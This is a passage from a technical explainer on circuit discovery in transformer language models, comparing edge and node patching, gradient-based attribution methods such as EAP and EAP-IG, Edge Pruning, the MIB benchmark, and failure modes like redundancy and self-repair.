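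Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test a popular explanation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Nathan" occurs early in a text and another "N" appears later, such a head predicts "athan". In the simplest account, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head uses those marks as keys to find the token that followed the first "N". The induction head's query and value, in this account, depend only on the tokens at their own positions.

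They tested this account on two induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. On their scale, 0% means a hypothesis predicts the model's loss no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% means it reproduces the loss on every token. The simple account scored 28.2%. Adding paths from tokens that the first layer had processed, and from slightly longer stretches of text, raised the score to 55.2%. The remaining errors suggested that one of the two heads also copies earlier words that are likely to recur, whether or not the preceding words match. Adding paths for this behaviour raised the score to 73.5%.

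The original account says that the earlier head matters for the induction heads' keys but not for their queries or values, which a hypothesis about nodes could not have expressed. Still, the test misses cancellation, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count a set of paths as unimportant if the paths approximately cancel. In the toy network, the hypothesis that neither path from A to y matters would pass perfectly.

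The name "path patching" now has more than one meaning. *APP* (2025) calls it one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* uses the name for an intervention on a single sender and receiver. So does *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, which replaces the signal on one edge. (The survey also subtracts the patched metric from the clean one, so its scores have the opposite sign to the edge effects here.)

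### Two paths through one MLP block

Some interventions on paths cannot be built from edge patches. *How To Do Patching Fast* gives an example with heads P and Q in one layer, an MLP block M after them, and heads R₁ and R₂ in the next layer. The aim is to patch only two paths, the one from P through M to R₁ and the one from Q through M to R₂.

For example, suppose P and Q are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run, and M = P + 2Q. R₁ should receive 2, which is M's output if only P changes, and R₂ should receive 1, which is M's output if only Q changes.

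| Intervention | R₁ receives from M | R₂ receives from M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Patch the edge from P to M | 2 | 2 |
| Patch the edge from Q to M | 1 | 1 |
| Patch both edges | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the two chosen paths | 2 | 1 |

Patching the edges that leave M doesn't help, because each edge can carry only M's current output or its stored output from another run, and M has only one current output at a time. To get both 2 and 1, M would have to run on two different mixtures of inputs and send one result to each receiver. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make this possible by copying M.

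Edge patching can isolate the path from P through M to R₁ if we run the counterfactual input and patch clean signals into every edge outside that path. M then outputs 2, which goes to R₁, while R₂ gets the stored clean value of 3. The more obvious approach, patching the edge from P to M, fails because it also changes what R₂ receives. More generally, edge patches can reproduce a path intervention if every copy of a given node has the same input.

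The computation needed to copy nodes generally grows exponentially with depth, because each layer multiplies the number of copies. AutoCircuit does not implement path patching for this reason.

### Isolating one path at a time

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, tried to get the precision of paths without copying the network. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, follows a change along a single path. For a path that starts at a and goes through b and c, it computes

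change in a = a's counterfactual output − a's clean output

change in b = b(clean input + change in a) − b(clean input)

change in c = c(clean input + change in b) − c(clean input)

and adds the last change to the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. Only the nodes on the path have to run again. An edge patch from a to b would let the change in b reach every later component, but here it reaches only c. For the path from P through M to R₁, the method changes M's output by −1, so R₁ reads 2 while R₂ still reads 3.

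A transformer has too many paths to test them all, so Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that a longer path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when effects cancel. For example, a component M might output P − Q, where P and Q both fall from 1 to 0 between the two runs. M then outputs 0 in both runs, so the search stops there, even though patching P's path alone would change M's output by −1.

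In GPT-2 Small, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. On the MIB benchmark, the search and edge patching both had a distance of 0.02 from this model's full behaviour, compared with 0.75 for edges chosen at random. For Qwen-2.5, a larger model, the search's distance on the same task was 0.57, worse than the 0.49 for edge patching and not much better than the 0.72 for random edges. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges in a model with many more layers. The search needs exponentially more computation as the threshold falls, so they do not consider the current version suitable for much larger models.

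I don't think these scores settle whether tracing whole paths is worthwhile. The benchmark accepts only edge scores, so Brunello and colleagues had to score each edge by summing the scores of the paths through it. Summing discards the information about which edges work together, which was the reason for tracing paths.

### Neurons, heads and nodes with several roles

The comparison between nodes and edges depends on what the researcher calls a node. Strictly, neuron-level patching replaces the output of one neuron in an MLP block, but researchers can patch an attention head, a whole block or a learned feature in the same way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list studies that patch units as large as a range of several MLP layers.

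Researchers can choose how finely to divide the model separately from how many later components receive the patch. Patching one MLP neuron changes a small part of the block's output for every later component, while patching the edge from the whole block to one head changes the block's entire output, but only for that head. Researchers can also combine the two by patching the signal from one neuron to one head.

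Patching edges is especially useful when a node has several roles, because each route into and out of the node can be tested separately. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for removing edges instead of nodes. For example, a neuron might respond both to insults and to the names of diseases, with one later head using it to continue an insult and another using it to continue a medical text. Removing the neuron would damage both abilities, but cutting only its edge to the first head would leave the medical ability intact.

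Edge patching can separate a sender's roles only if those roles have different receivers. An edge carries everything the sender writes, so patching it cannot separate two signals that go to the same place. In the name task, for example, the four steering heads send the copying heads both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by varying the counterfactual sentence while patching the four heads as nodes. Using random names but keeping the original positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the repeated name but reversing the position information lowered it to −0.99, so the position signal mattered more.

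### Cutting 12 edges to reduce toxic text

If a node's roles depend on different edges, cutting a few of those edges should remove an unwanted behaviour with little damage to others. Li and colleagues' 2023 experiment, which cut 12 edges in GPT-2 Small, is a practical test of this. They call the method targeted edge ablation.

They used 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and toxic comments from a board on the forum 4chan. The search for edges minimised

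loss on ordinary text − 0.2 × loss on toxic text + a penalty for each edge removed

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. The penalty grew during the search, to encourage it to find a set of edges that worked and then make the set smaller. Li and colleagues compared the result with two methods that change the weights. Fine-tuning trained the model further on the same two kinds of text. Task arithmetic trained a copy to produce toxic text and then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original model.

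| Model | Toxicity after toxic prompts | Toxicity after the worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges set to zero | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges set to their means | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

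Cutting 12 edges reduced toxicity by about a quarter on average and hardly affected the loss on other text. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the toxicity but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text after a toxic passage. The edge cuts were meant to make toxic text harder for the model to predict, but cutting 12 edges raised the loss on toxic text only from 4.954 to 5.027, and cutting 84 lowered it to 4.895.

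Li and colleagues did not compare their method with removing nodes. Removing twelve edges is a smaller change than removing one head from layer 0, which would cut 145 edges, but removing a few well-chosen heads might have reduced toxicity just as much without doing more damage. The experiment shows that removing a small set of edges can weaken a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, but not whether edges are a better target than nodes.

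A smaller experiment from the same work comes closer to testing whether edges can separate roles. Li and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, treating each weight as an edge. They grouped the ten digits into five pairs, each sharing one output neuron, so disabling the output neuron for 3 would also impair recognition of the digit paired with it. Cutting 400 of about 38,000 edges lowered accuracy on 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, which is about chance. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

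## How are the important edges found among thousands?

Measuring every edge effect separately takes longer in larger models, because they have more edges and each patched run is slower. Researchers therefore use search methods. The three main ones are removing edges step by step until only a circuit is left, estimating all the edge effects at once from gradients, and using gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

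### Removing edges step by step

Early circuit researchers worked by hand, starting at the output and moving backwards through repeated patching experiments. Conmy and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The user supplies clean inputs, counterfactual inputs and a threshold τ, and the algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. Run the counterfactual inputs and store every node's output.
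2. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time, starting with those from the latest senders. Patch the edge, and keep all previously removed edges patched too.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the patched model. If the new patch raised it by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore the edge.
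5. After the last node, return the remaining edges as the circuit.

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Step 4 also removes any edge whose patch lowers the divergence, because a negative change is below τ.

ACDC tests each edge in a graph from which it has already removed others, so it can find edges that individual measurements miss. In the network from the previous section, A feeds B and C, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − B − C), and A falls from 1 to 0. Each of the four edges has an effect of 0 when patched alone. Suppose ACDC starts with the edge from C to y, and uses the change in y instead of the KL divergence. Patching that edge leaves y at 1, so ACDC removes it. Patching the edge from B to y now lowers y to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge. C no longer affects y, so ACDC removes the edge from A to C, but it keeps the edge from A to B. This leaves the route from A through B to y. If ACDC had started with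 the edge from B to y, it would have kept the route through C instead. Conmy and colleagues report one experiment in which the order made a difference.

Researchers tested ACDC on tasks whose circuits others had already found by hand. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a two-digit number above 17. The counterfactual sentences use a first year ending in 01, so almost any two-digit continuation is correct. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. However, ACDC's success depended on its settings. It did well with a task-specific metric when the task was completing documentation for Python functions. On the Mary and John task, it did worse with the logit difference than with KL divergence.

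ACDC is still slow because it needs about one run per edge. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 Small with 200 examples of the name task, which took more than five hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. With 400 examples, it took more than eleven hours.

### Estimating every edge effect from one backward pass

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating each patch as a small change and predicting its effect from the gradient. Let e be the clean signal on an edge, e′ the counterfactual signal and L the metric. If L followed a straight line between the two signals, the slope at e would give the effect of the patch exactly. In general it gives an approximation:

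L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

The signals are vectors, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

This would not save much if every edge needed its own gradient. But the receiver's input is a sum with e as one of its terms, so a small change in e changes the input by exactly the same amount. The slope with respect to e therefore equals the slope with respect to the receiver's input, whichever sender e comes from. All the edges into one receiver share one gradient. If zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the clean and counterfactual outputs of sender u, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient at the input of receiver v, then

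attribution score of the edge from u to v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Syed and colleagues applied this formula to every edge in the graph and called the method edge attribution patching, or EAP. It uses two forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model, and one backward pass, which works back from the output and computes the gradient at every point along the way:

1. Run the counterfactual input and store each sender's output.
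2. Run the clean input and store each sender's output again.
3. Run the backward pass from the clean run's metric and store the gradient at each receiver's input.
4. For each edge, multiply the sender's difference by the receiver's gradient.

For example, if a sender's output changes by (0.5, −1) and the gradient at the receiver's input is (2, 0.3), the edge's score is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. GPT-2 Small has 157 senders and 445 receiver inputs, counting queries, keys and values separately, so 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges.

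Nanda reckons that a backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, which puts the total at about four runs per pair of sentences. By his estimate, patching every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching. (His version puts clean signals into the counterfactual run and takes the gradient there. EAP takes it in the clean run, which matches the definition of an edge effect used so far.)

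The scores of all the edges leaving a node add up to the node's attribution score, because the gradients along those edges sum to the node's gradient. In the toy network with y = 3B − 3C + 1, A changes by −2 and the gradients at the inputs of B and C are 3 and −3, so the edges from A to B and C score −6 and +6, and A scores 0. These scores match the true effects because y is linear in each receiver's input between 0 and 2. Once the gradients are stored, scoring edges takes little more computation than scoring nodes, unlike with real patching.

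The estimate goes wrong when the slope changes between the two signals. Suppose y = ReLU(A − 1), and A goes from 2 in the clean run to 0 in the counterfactual run:

true effect = ReLU(−1) − ReLU(1) = 0 − 1 = −1

attribution score = (0 − 2) × 1 = −2

The slope is 1 at A = 2 but drops to 0 once A falls below 1. The gradient at the clean value doesn't reflect this drop, so the score is twice the true effect. If the two runs were swapped, the slope at the clean value would be 0, so the edge would score 0 even though its true effect would be +1.

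Nanda expected the approximation to be decent for small signals, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends using the method for exploration and checking the highest-scoring results with real patching. Overlooking an important component is then a worse error than overrating an unimportant one, because the check would catch only the second error.

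Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks, using circuits found by hand as the standard. EAP recovered the circuits better on two of the tasks, even though its scores were poor estimates of the true effects. On the documentation task, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the measured edge effects (R² = 0.27) and were roughly twice as large as those effects. A ranking based on inaccurate scores can still be useful if the important edges stay near the top. The hand-found circuits were also an imperfect standard, since people may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. Syed and colleagues got the best results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it kept, which is the approach they recommend.

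### Averaging the gradient between the two runs

Hanna and colleagues addressed the changing slope with integrated gradients, a method from earlier work on which parts of an input matter to a network. Instead of the gradient in the clean run, their method, EAP-IG, uses an average of gradients taken between the counterfactual run and the clean run. In the example above, the slope is 0 for the half of the range below A = 1 and 1 for the half above it, so the average is 0.5:

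integrated-gradients score = (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1

This equals the true effect, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives the total change in the function.

In practice, the slope is averaged over a few points. Hanna and colleagues use five, the last of which is the clean run. In the example, these are A = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the slopes are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The average slope is 0.6, which gives a score of −1.2, still much closer to the true effect than −2.

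At each of its five points, EAP-IG runs the model on a blend of the two sentences' token embeddings. This changes all the activations together, whereas an edge patch changes only one signal. Although averaging fixes one kind of error, this difference can introduce another when the model multiplies signals, as an attention head does with attention weights and values. If y = P × Q, and P and Q both fall from 1 to 0 between the runs, patching P alone changes y by −1. The slope with respect to P equals Q, which is 1 in the clean run, so EAP correctly scores the edge at −1. EAP-IG averages Q over the blended runs and scores the edge at −0.5 (or −0.6 with five points).

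A variant, EAP-IG-activations, instead blends the outputs of nodes, one layer at a time. It needs about one pass per point per layer, or 60 for GPT-2 Small rather than 5.

KL divergence can also be used as a metric with blended runs, because its slope is zero in the clean run but not in the blended ones.

Hanna and colleagues then tested whether the resulting circuits were faithful, which earlier comparisons had not done. They scored the edges of GPT-2 Small on six tasks and used greedy search to build circuits from the scores. The search starts at the output and works backwards, adding high-scoring edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit. Finally, they pruned nodes that lacked an input or a path to the output.

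EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on every task, and sometimes much more so. On a task that required choosing a verb that agrees with the subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are", EAP's circuits were useless until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and without that edge many later nodes had no input. At 100 and 200 edges, pruning left nothing of the circuit. Neither method was good enough on the name task. With the logit difference, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

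EAP-IG's scores correlated better than EAP's with the measured edge effects, with correlations always above 0.8, and they better matched the measured effects on which edges belonged in roughly the top 50. Its total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, so more accurate estimates of edge effects don't fully explain the improvement. Errors among the top edges matter much more than errors among the thousands of edges with almost no effect, because a circuit can fail if one edge near the input is missing.

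### Learning which edges to keep

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge on its own. In the network where either B or C is enough to keep y at 1, the slope in the clean run is 0 for both routes, so EAP scores every edge at 0, just as individual patching does. Bhaskar and colleagues instead search for a set of edges that works together. Their method, Edge Pruning, freezes the model's weights and, like the search for the 12 edges behind toxic text, gives each edge a mask value, from 0 (patched with the counterfactual signal) to 1 (intact). Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise

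KL divergence from the full model + a penalty for keeping too many edges

The penalty tightens during training until the circuit is close to a target size. To push the masks towards 0 or 1, training draws each mask's value at random from an adjustable distribution that gives those two values extra probability. Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching very small circuits with edge masks alone, so they also gave each node a mask that can switch off all its outgoing edges at once. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns the masks into a definite list of edges.

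They compared the methods on a varied version of the name task with 30 sentence templates. Unlike earlier researchers, they tested the circuits on sentences that had played no part in the search. All the circuits below keep about 3.4% of GPT-2 Small's edges, and the times are for one H100:

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | |
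| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than guessing at this size. Its running time hardly grew with the number of examples because it used a fixed number of training steps. The comparison did not include EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues were developing at about the same time.

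Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has nearly 4 million edges, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt gave an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave three worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87%, compared with 89%. The two circuits shared 653 edges, about 1,700 times as many as expected by chance. Those shared edges alone scored 73% with the instruction and 68% with the examples. The model therefore seems to use much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

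The search took 32 H100 GPUs, partly because storing each node's output separately takes more memory than keeping one running total. A list of 1,041 edges doesn't explain how the circuit works, and Bhaskar and colleagues analysed only a small region of it by hand.

### A common benchmark

By 2024, researchers were comparing methods using different tasks, counterfactuals, metrics and circuit sizes. Mueller and colleagues designed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to settle such comparisons. For circuits, it covers four models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are the name task, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. MIB excludes tasks that a model cannot do,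 such as the colour questions for GPT-2 Small, which answers 6% of them correctly.

Each method scores the edges and then has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, the two measures are

CPR = area under f(k), from k = 0 to 1

CMD = area between f(k) and 1, from k = 0 to 1

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher the more strongly circuits favour the right answer, even if they favour it more strongly than the model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how much the circuits' behaviour differs from the model's, so its best value is 0. If a method's circuits all had a faithfulness of 1.5, its CPR would be 1.5, which is good, but its CMD would be 0.5, which is poor. To score well on CPR, a method should pick the edges with the highest positive scores. To score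 well on CMD, it should also pick edges with large negative scores, because the model uses those too.

The table gives CMD, where lower is better, for some of the combinations. The learned masks come from a method by Li and Janson that resembles Edge Pruning. The original benchmark did not include Edge Pruning itself.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 |
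|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |
| Node scores with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG performs best on average on both measures. Its lead in CMD is small, with averages over all 11 combinations of about 0.07 for EAP-IG, 0.08 for EAP and 0.09 for EAP-IG-activations. Most of the gap between EAP-IG and EAP comes from the name task in Qwen-2.5.

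Circuits built from node scores did much worse, averaging about 0.32, partly because the benchmark counts all the outgoing edges of every included node toward the circuit's size. A single early head can therefore take up a large share of the edges allowed in a small circuit. The result shows that choosing edges gives a more compact circuit, as one would expect from the finer unit, but not that node scores pick out the wrong nodes.

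More surprisingly, real edge patching was the best method in only one of the three combinations where it was practical to run. Mueller and colleagues also tested methods on a small model they had trained to follow a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one. Guessing would score 0.5, EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, and real patching scored 0.28. They suggest that real patching may have scored low because it is slow and they ran it on fewer examples, although noise alone should push the score towards 0.5, not below it. They also suggest that even a perfect measurement of each edge by itself may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are patched together.

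The choice of replacement value mattered more than the choice among the leading methods. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, EAP had a distance of 0.03 with counterfactual signals and 0.29 with means. But the benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual signals, which favours methods that also use them in the search.

CMD also reveals little about small circuits, because it gives equal weight to every part of the range from 0 to 100% of the edges. A method whose circuits fail completely up to 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a distance of only 0.034, close to the scores of the leading methods on the name task. This may explain why EAP does so well here but did so badly in the comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues, who tested circuits with 3.4% of the edges, although they also used different counterfactuals. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough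 to study should look at faithfulness at that size.

### The 2025 shared task

In November 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a shared task in which teams tried to improve on the benchmark's results. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods. They first used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, which is slower, so that it could refine a shortlist. Mask values have no sign, so the team took each edge's sign from its original EAP-IG score or from the gradient of the metric with respect to the mask. They then averaged the result with the scores from EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG-activations.

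On the private test set, the combination raised the average CPR from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83, the best on the leaderboard. Most of the gain came from the name task in GPT-2 Small, where CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.43. A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits favour the right name 2.4 times as strongly as the full model does. The average CMD stayed at 0.03, so the combination was better than EAP-IG at finding edges that support the right answer, but no better at reproducing the full model's behaviour.

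Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how to choose edges from them. They recomputed the scores on ten random resamples of the training data. The scores of 9.1% of edges changed sign for the name task in GPT-2 Small, and 6.5% did for the colour questions in Qwen-2.5. These edges may support the right answer in some sentences and oppose it in others, or their scores may be noise. For CPR, the team dropped edges whose scores were not reliably positive or negative. For CMD, they reserved a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores.

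Nikankin and colleagues also replaced greedy search with integer linear programming, an optimisation method that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score for a given size. The new procedures beat greedy search slightly in four of six combinations on each measure. The largest improvement in CMD was from 0.185 to 0.182. They note that the optimiser was much better at maximising the total score, but the circuits were hardly more faithful, which suggests that the problem is in the scores rather than the selection. Another problem may be that the method adds up scores for edges that depend on each other.

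### Searching without counterfactual prompts

All the leading methods in the benchmark need matched counterfactual prompts. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases instead. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, relies on gradients with respect to the model's weights. Gradients from sentences with the same meaning should share whatever the task requires and differ in whatever depends on the wording.

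For each task, they took 100 examples with five paraphrases each and went through these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the weights for every paraphrase, and average the five gradients for each example.
2. In each layer, group the attention heads into one block and the two weight matrices of the MLP into another.
3. For each block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the 100 averaged gradients.
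4. Score each head or matrix by its share of those directions, allowing for its number of weights, and multiply by how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across examples.

In GPT-2 Small, this method ranks 144 heads and 24 MLP matrices, but it does not score edges. To compare it with EAP and EAP-IG, Zhang and colleagues added up the absolute scores of each unit's edges and then patched the highest-ranked heads. On the six tasks they present in detail, their ranking was about as good as the EAP rankings, and on four of those tasks it was better among the top ten heads. On the name task, the top ten heads from both their method and EAP-IG all belonged to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues. Ranking heads by gradient size alone worked much worse, so the shared directions seem to carry useful information.

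The method still needs both right and wrong answers, because its loss compares one or more right completions with one or more wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also needed counterfactual prompts to evaluate the rankings, and they tested only GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which is about the same size. They suggest using the method to guide targeted patching, so someone studying connections could use it to shortlist heads before edge patching.

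Attribution graphs do give edges without counterfactual prompts, in this case between learned features. Researchers train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks that is built from such features. They then run a single prompt through it and hold the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed at their values for that prompt. What remains between one feature and the next is only addition and multiplication by constants. Each feature's input is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier features, along with contributions from the token embeddings, constant terms and the replacement's errors. The weight of an edge is

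sender's activation × the constant linking it to the receiver

If the sender's activation is 2 and the constant is 0.4, the edge contributes 0.8 to the receiver's input. One backward pass from a receiver gives the constants for all its incoming edges, so researchers don't have to patch each edge separately. These contributions measure what an edge adds to the receiver's input, unlike the edge effects described earlier, which measure a change in the model's output. They also describe the replacement model, so researchers check important edges by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

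## When does an edge score mislead?

An edge score misleads when a researcher treats it as the edge's importance to the behaviour in general. Actually patching an edge measures its effect exactly, but only for the inputs, replacement value and metric used. Gradient estimates of that effect add their own errors.

### Redundant edges

Two edges can each score 0 by themselves even though the output depends entirely on the signals they carry. Suppose B and C both copy A, and y = max(B, C). A is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. Patching only the edge from A to B gives y = max(0, 2) = 2, the same as in the clean run, so that edge scores 0. The edge from A to C scores 0 for the same reason. Patching both edges gives y = max(0, 0) = 0, so y falls by 2.

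Denoising finds both edges, as it did with the earlier receiver that needed either of two signals, but their scores add up to 4, twice the effect of restoring both edges together. The errors swap places if y needs both signals:

| Output | Noising one edge | Noising both | Denoising one edge | Denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = B + C | −2 | −4 | +2 | +4 |
| y = max(B, C) | 0 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
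| y = min(B, C) | −2 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call these three cases ADDER, OR and AND gates. They used ACDC to look for the gates in GPT-2 Small on the name task. OR gates usually joined functions in nearby layers, while ADDER gates spanned the longest distances. Someone who suspects redundancy could therefore start with senders a layer or two apart.

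The problem also occurs outside neat logical gates. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the effect of patching a component generally includes interaction effects, which measure how much that component's influence depends on the states of others. In the name task, components with strong interactions looked either irrelevant or more important than they were. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that trying to fix this by changing the estimator or the unit of analysis fails in predictable ways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), reviewing their work, notes that these interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, which is another reason to prefer counterfactual sentences that change as little as possible.

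### Self-repair

In the last example both routes were active all along. Trained models also contain components that contribute more when a patch weakens an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. Here is a small version:

H = X

K = ReLU(2 − H)

y = H + K

In the clean run X is 2, so H = 2, K = 0 and y = 2. Patching the edge from X to H with 0 gives H = 0, but K rises to 2 and y stays at 2. The edge scores 0, even though the whole output came through it in the clean run. If the edge from H to y is patched instead, K still receives the clean value of H, so it stays at 0 and y falls to 0. No component comes after the output, so nothing can compensate for a patch to an edge that ends there. Compensation is much more likely for an edge into an early head, because every later layer can react to the change in that head.

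McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this kind of compensation between whole layers. When they disabled one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and could give a model a reason to learn backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, looking at the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers were partly repaired, but none perfectly.

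Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured self-repair on the name task. When they removed the three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups along with the copying heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups were responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the copying heads again but held the backups at their clean outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, about half the rise in the backups' direct contribution.

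Some of the repair comes from heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the logit difference by suppressing a name that earlier heads have promoted. Without the copying heads, they have less to suppress, so they lower the logit difference less. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to these two heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. In their account, later components counteract an earlier one all the time, and removing it releases their opposing effect. They tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their clean values to their counterfactual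 values, and at each step measured how much the verdict depended on each of 81 later units.

A backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat for a while and then rise, whereas a unit that always counteracts the neurons should change in proportion to their signal, giving a straight line. Of the 81 units, 68 had reliably sloping lines, and 52 of those sloped in the direction that opposes the neurons. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted two intermediate steps reasonably well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). The slopes tended to be steeper where the neurons' output weights lined up better with the later unit's input weights, which can be calculated without running the model.

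This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those units. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth, and studied them on only one task, at one token position. On the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

Patching the edge between two components in a clean run should have a measurable effect if the later one always opposes the earlier one. But patching the edges of a completely dormant backup one at a time has no effect, and Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the primary component is removed. Their eight backups already contributed 0.57 in the clean run, so as a group they were not dormant.

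A backup head may work without responding to the direct edge from the heads it backs up. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares two interventions on a group of retrieval heads. Disabling the heads completely made the selected backup heads contribute more. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the backups' inputs left the backups' output about the same or slightly lower. The direct edges alone therefore don't explain why the backups respond, and a low score on those edges would be little evidence about whether the backups matter.

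To find hidden backups, Gong and colleagues remove a known set of heads, measure every other head again, and rank the heads by how much their effects grew. This ranking put a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking computed on the intact model. The same method should work for edges. It would need roughly one extra run per edge, whereas testing all pairs of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges would need about 528 million runs. But it requires a plausible circuit to remove first. The results were also weaker across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, where the rank correlation between the growth in a head's effect and the head's measured share of the repair averaged only 0.12.

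### Inputs that no real sentence produces

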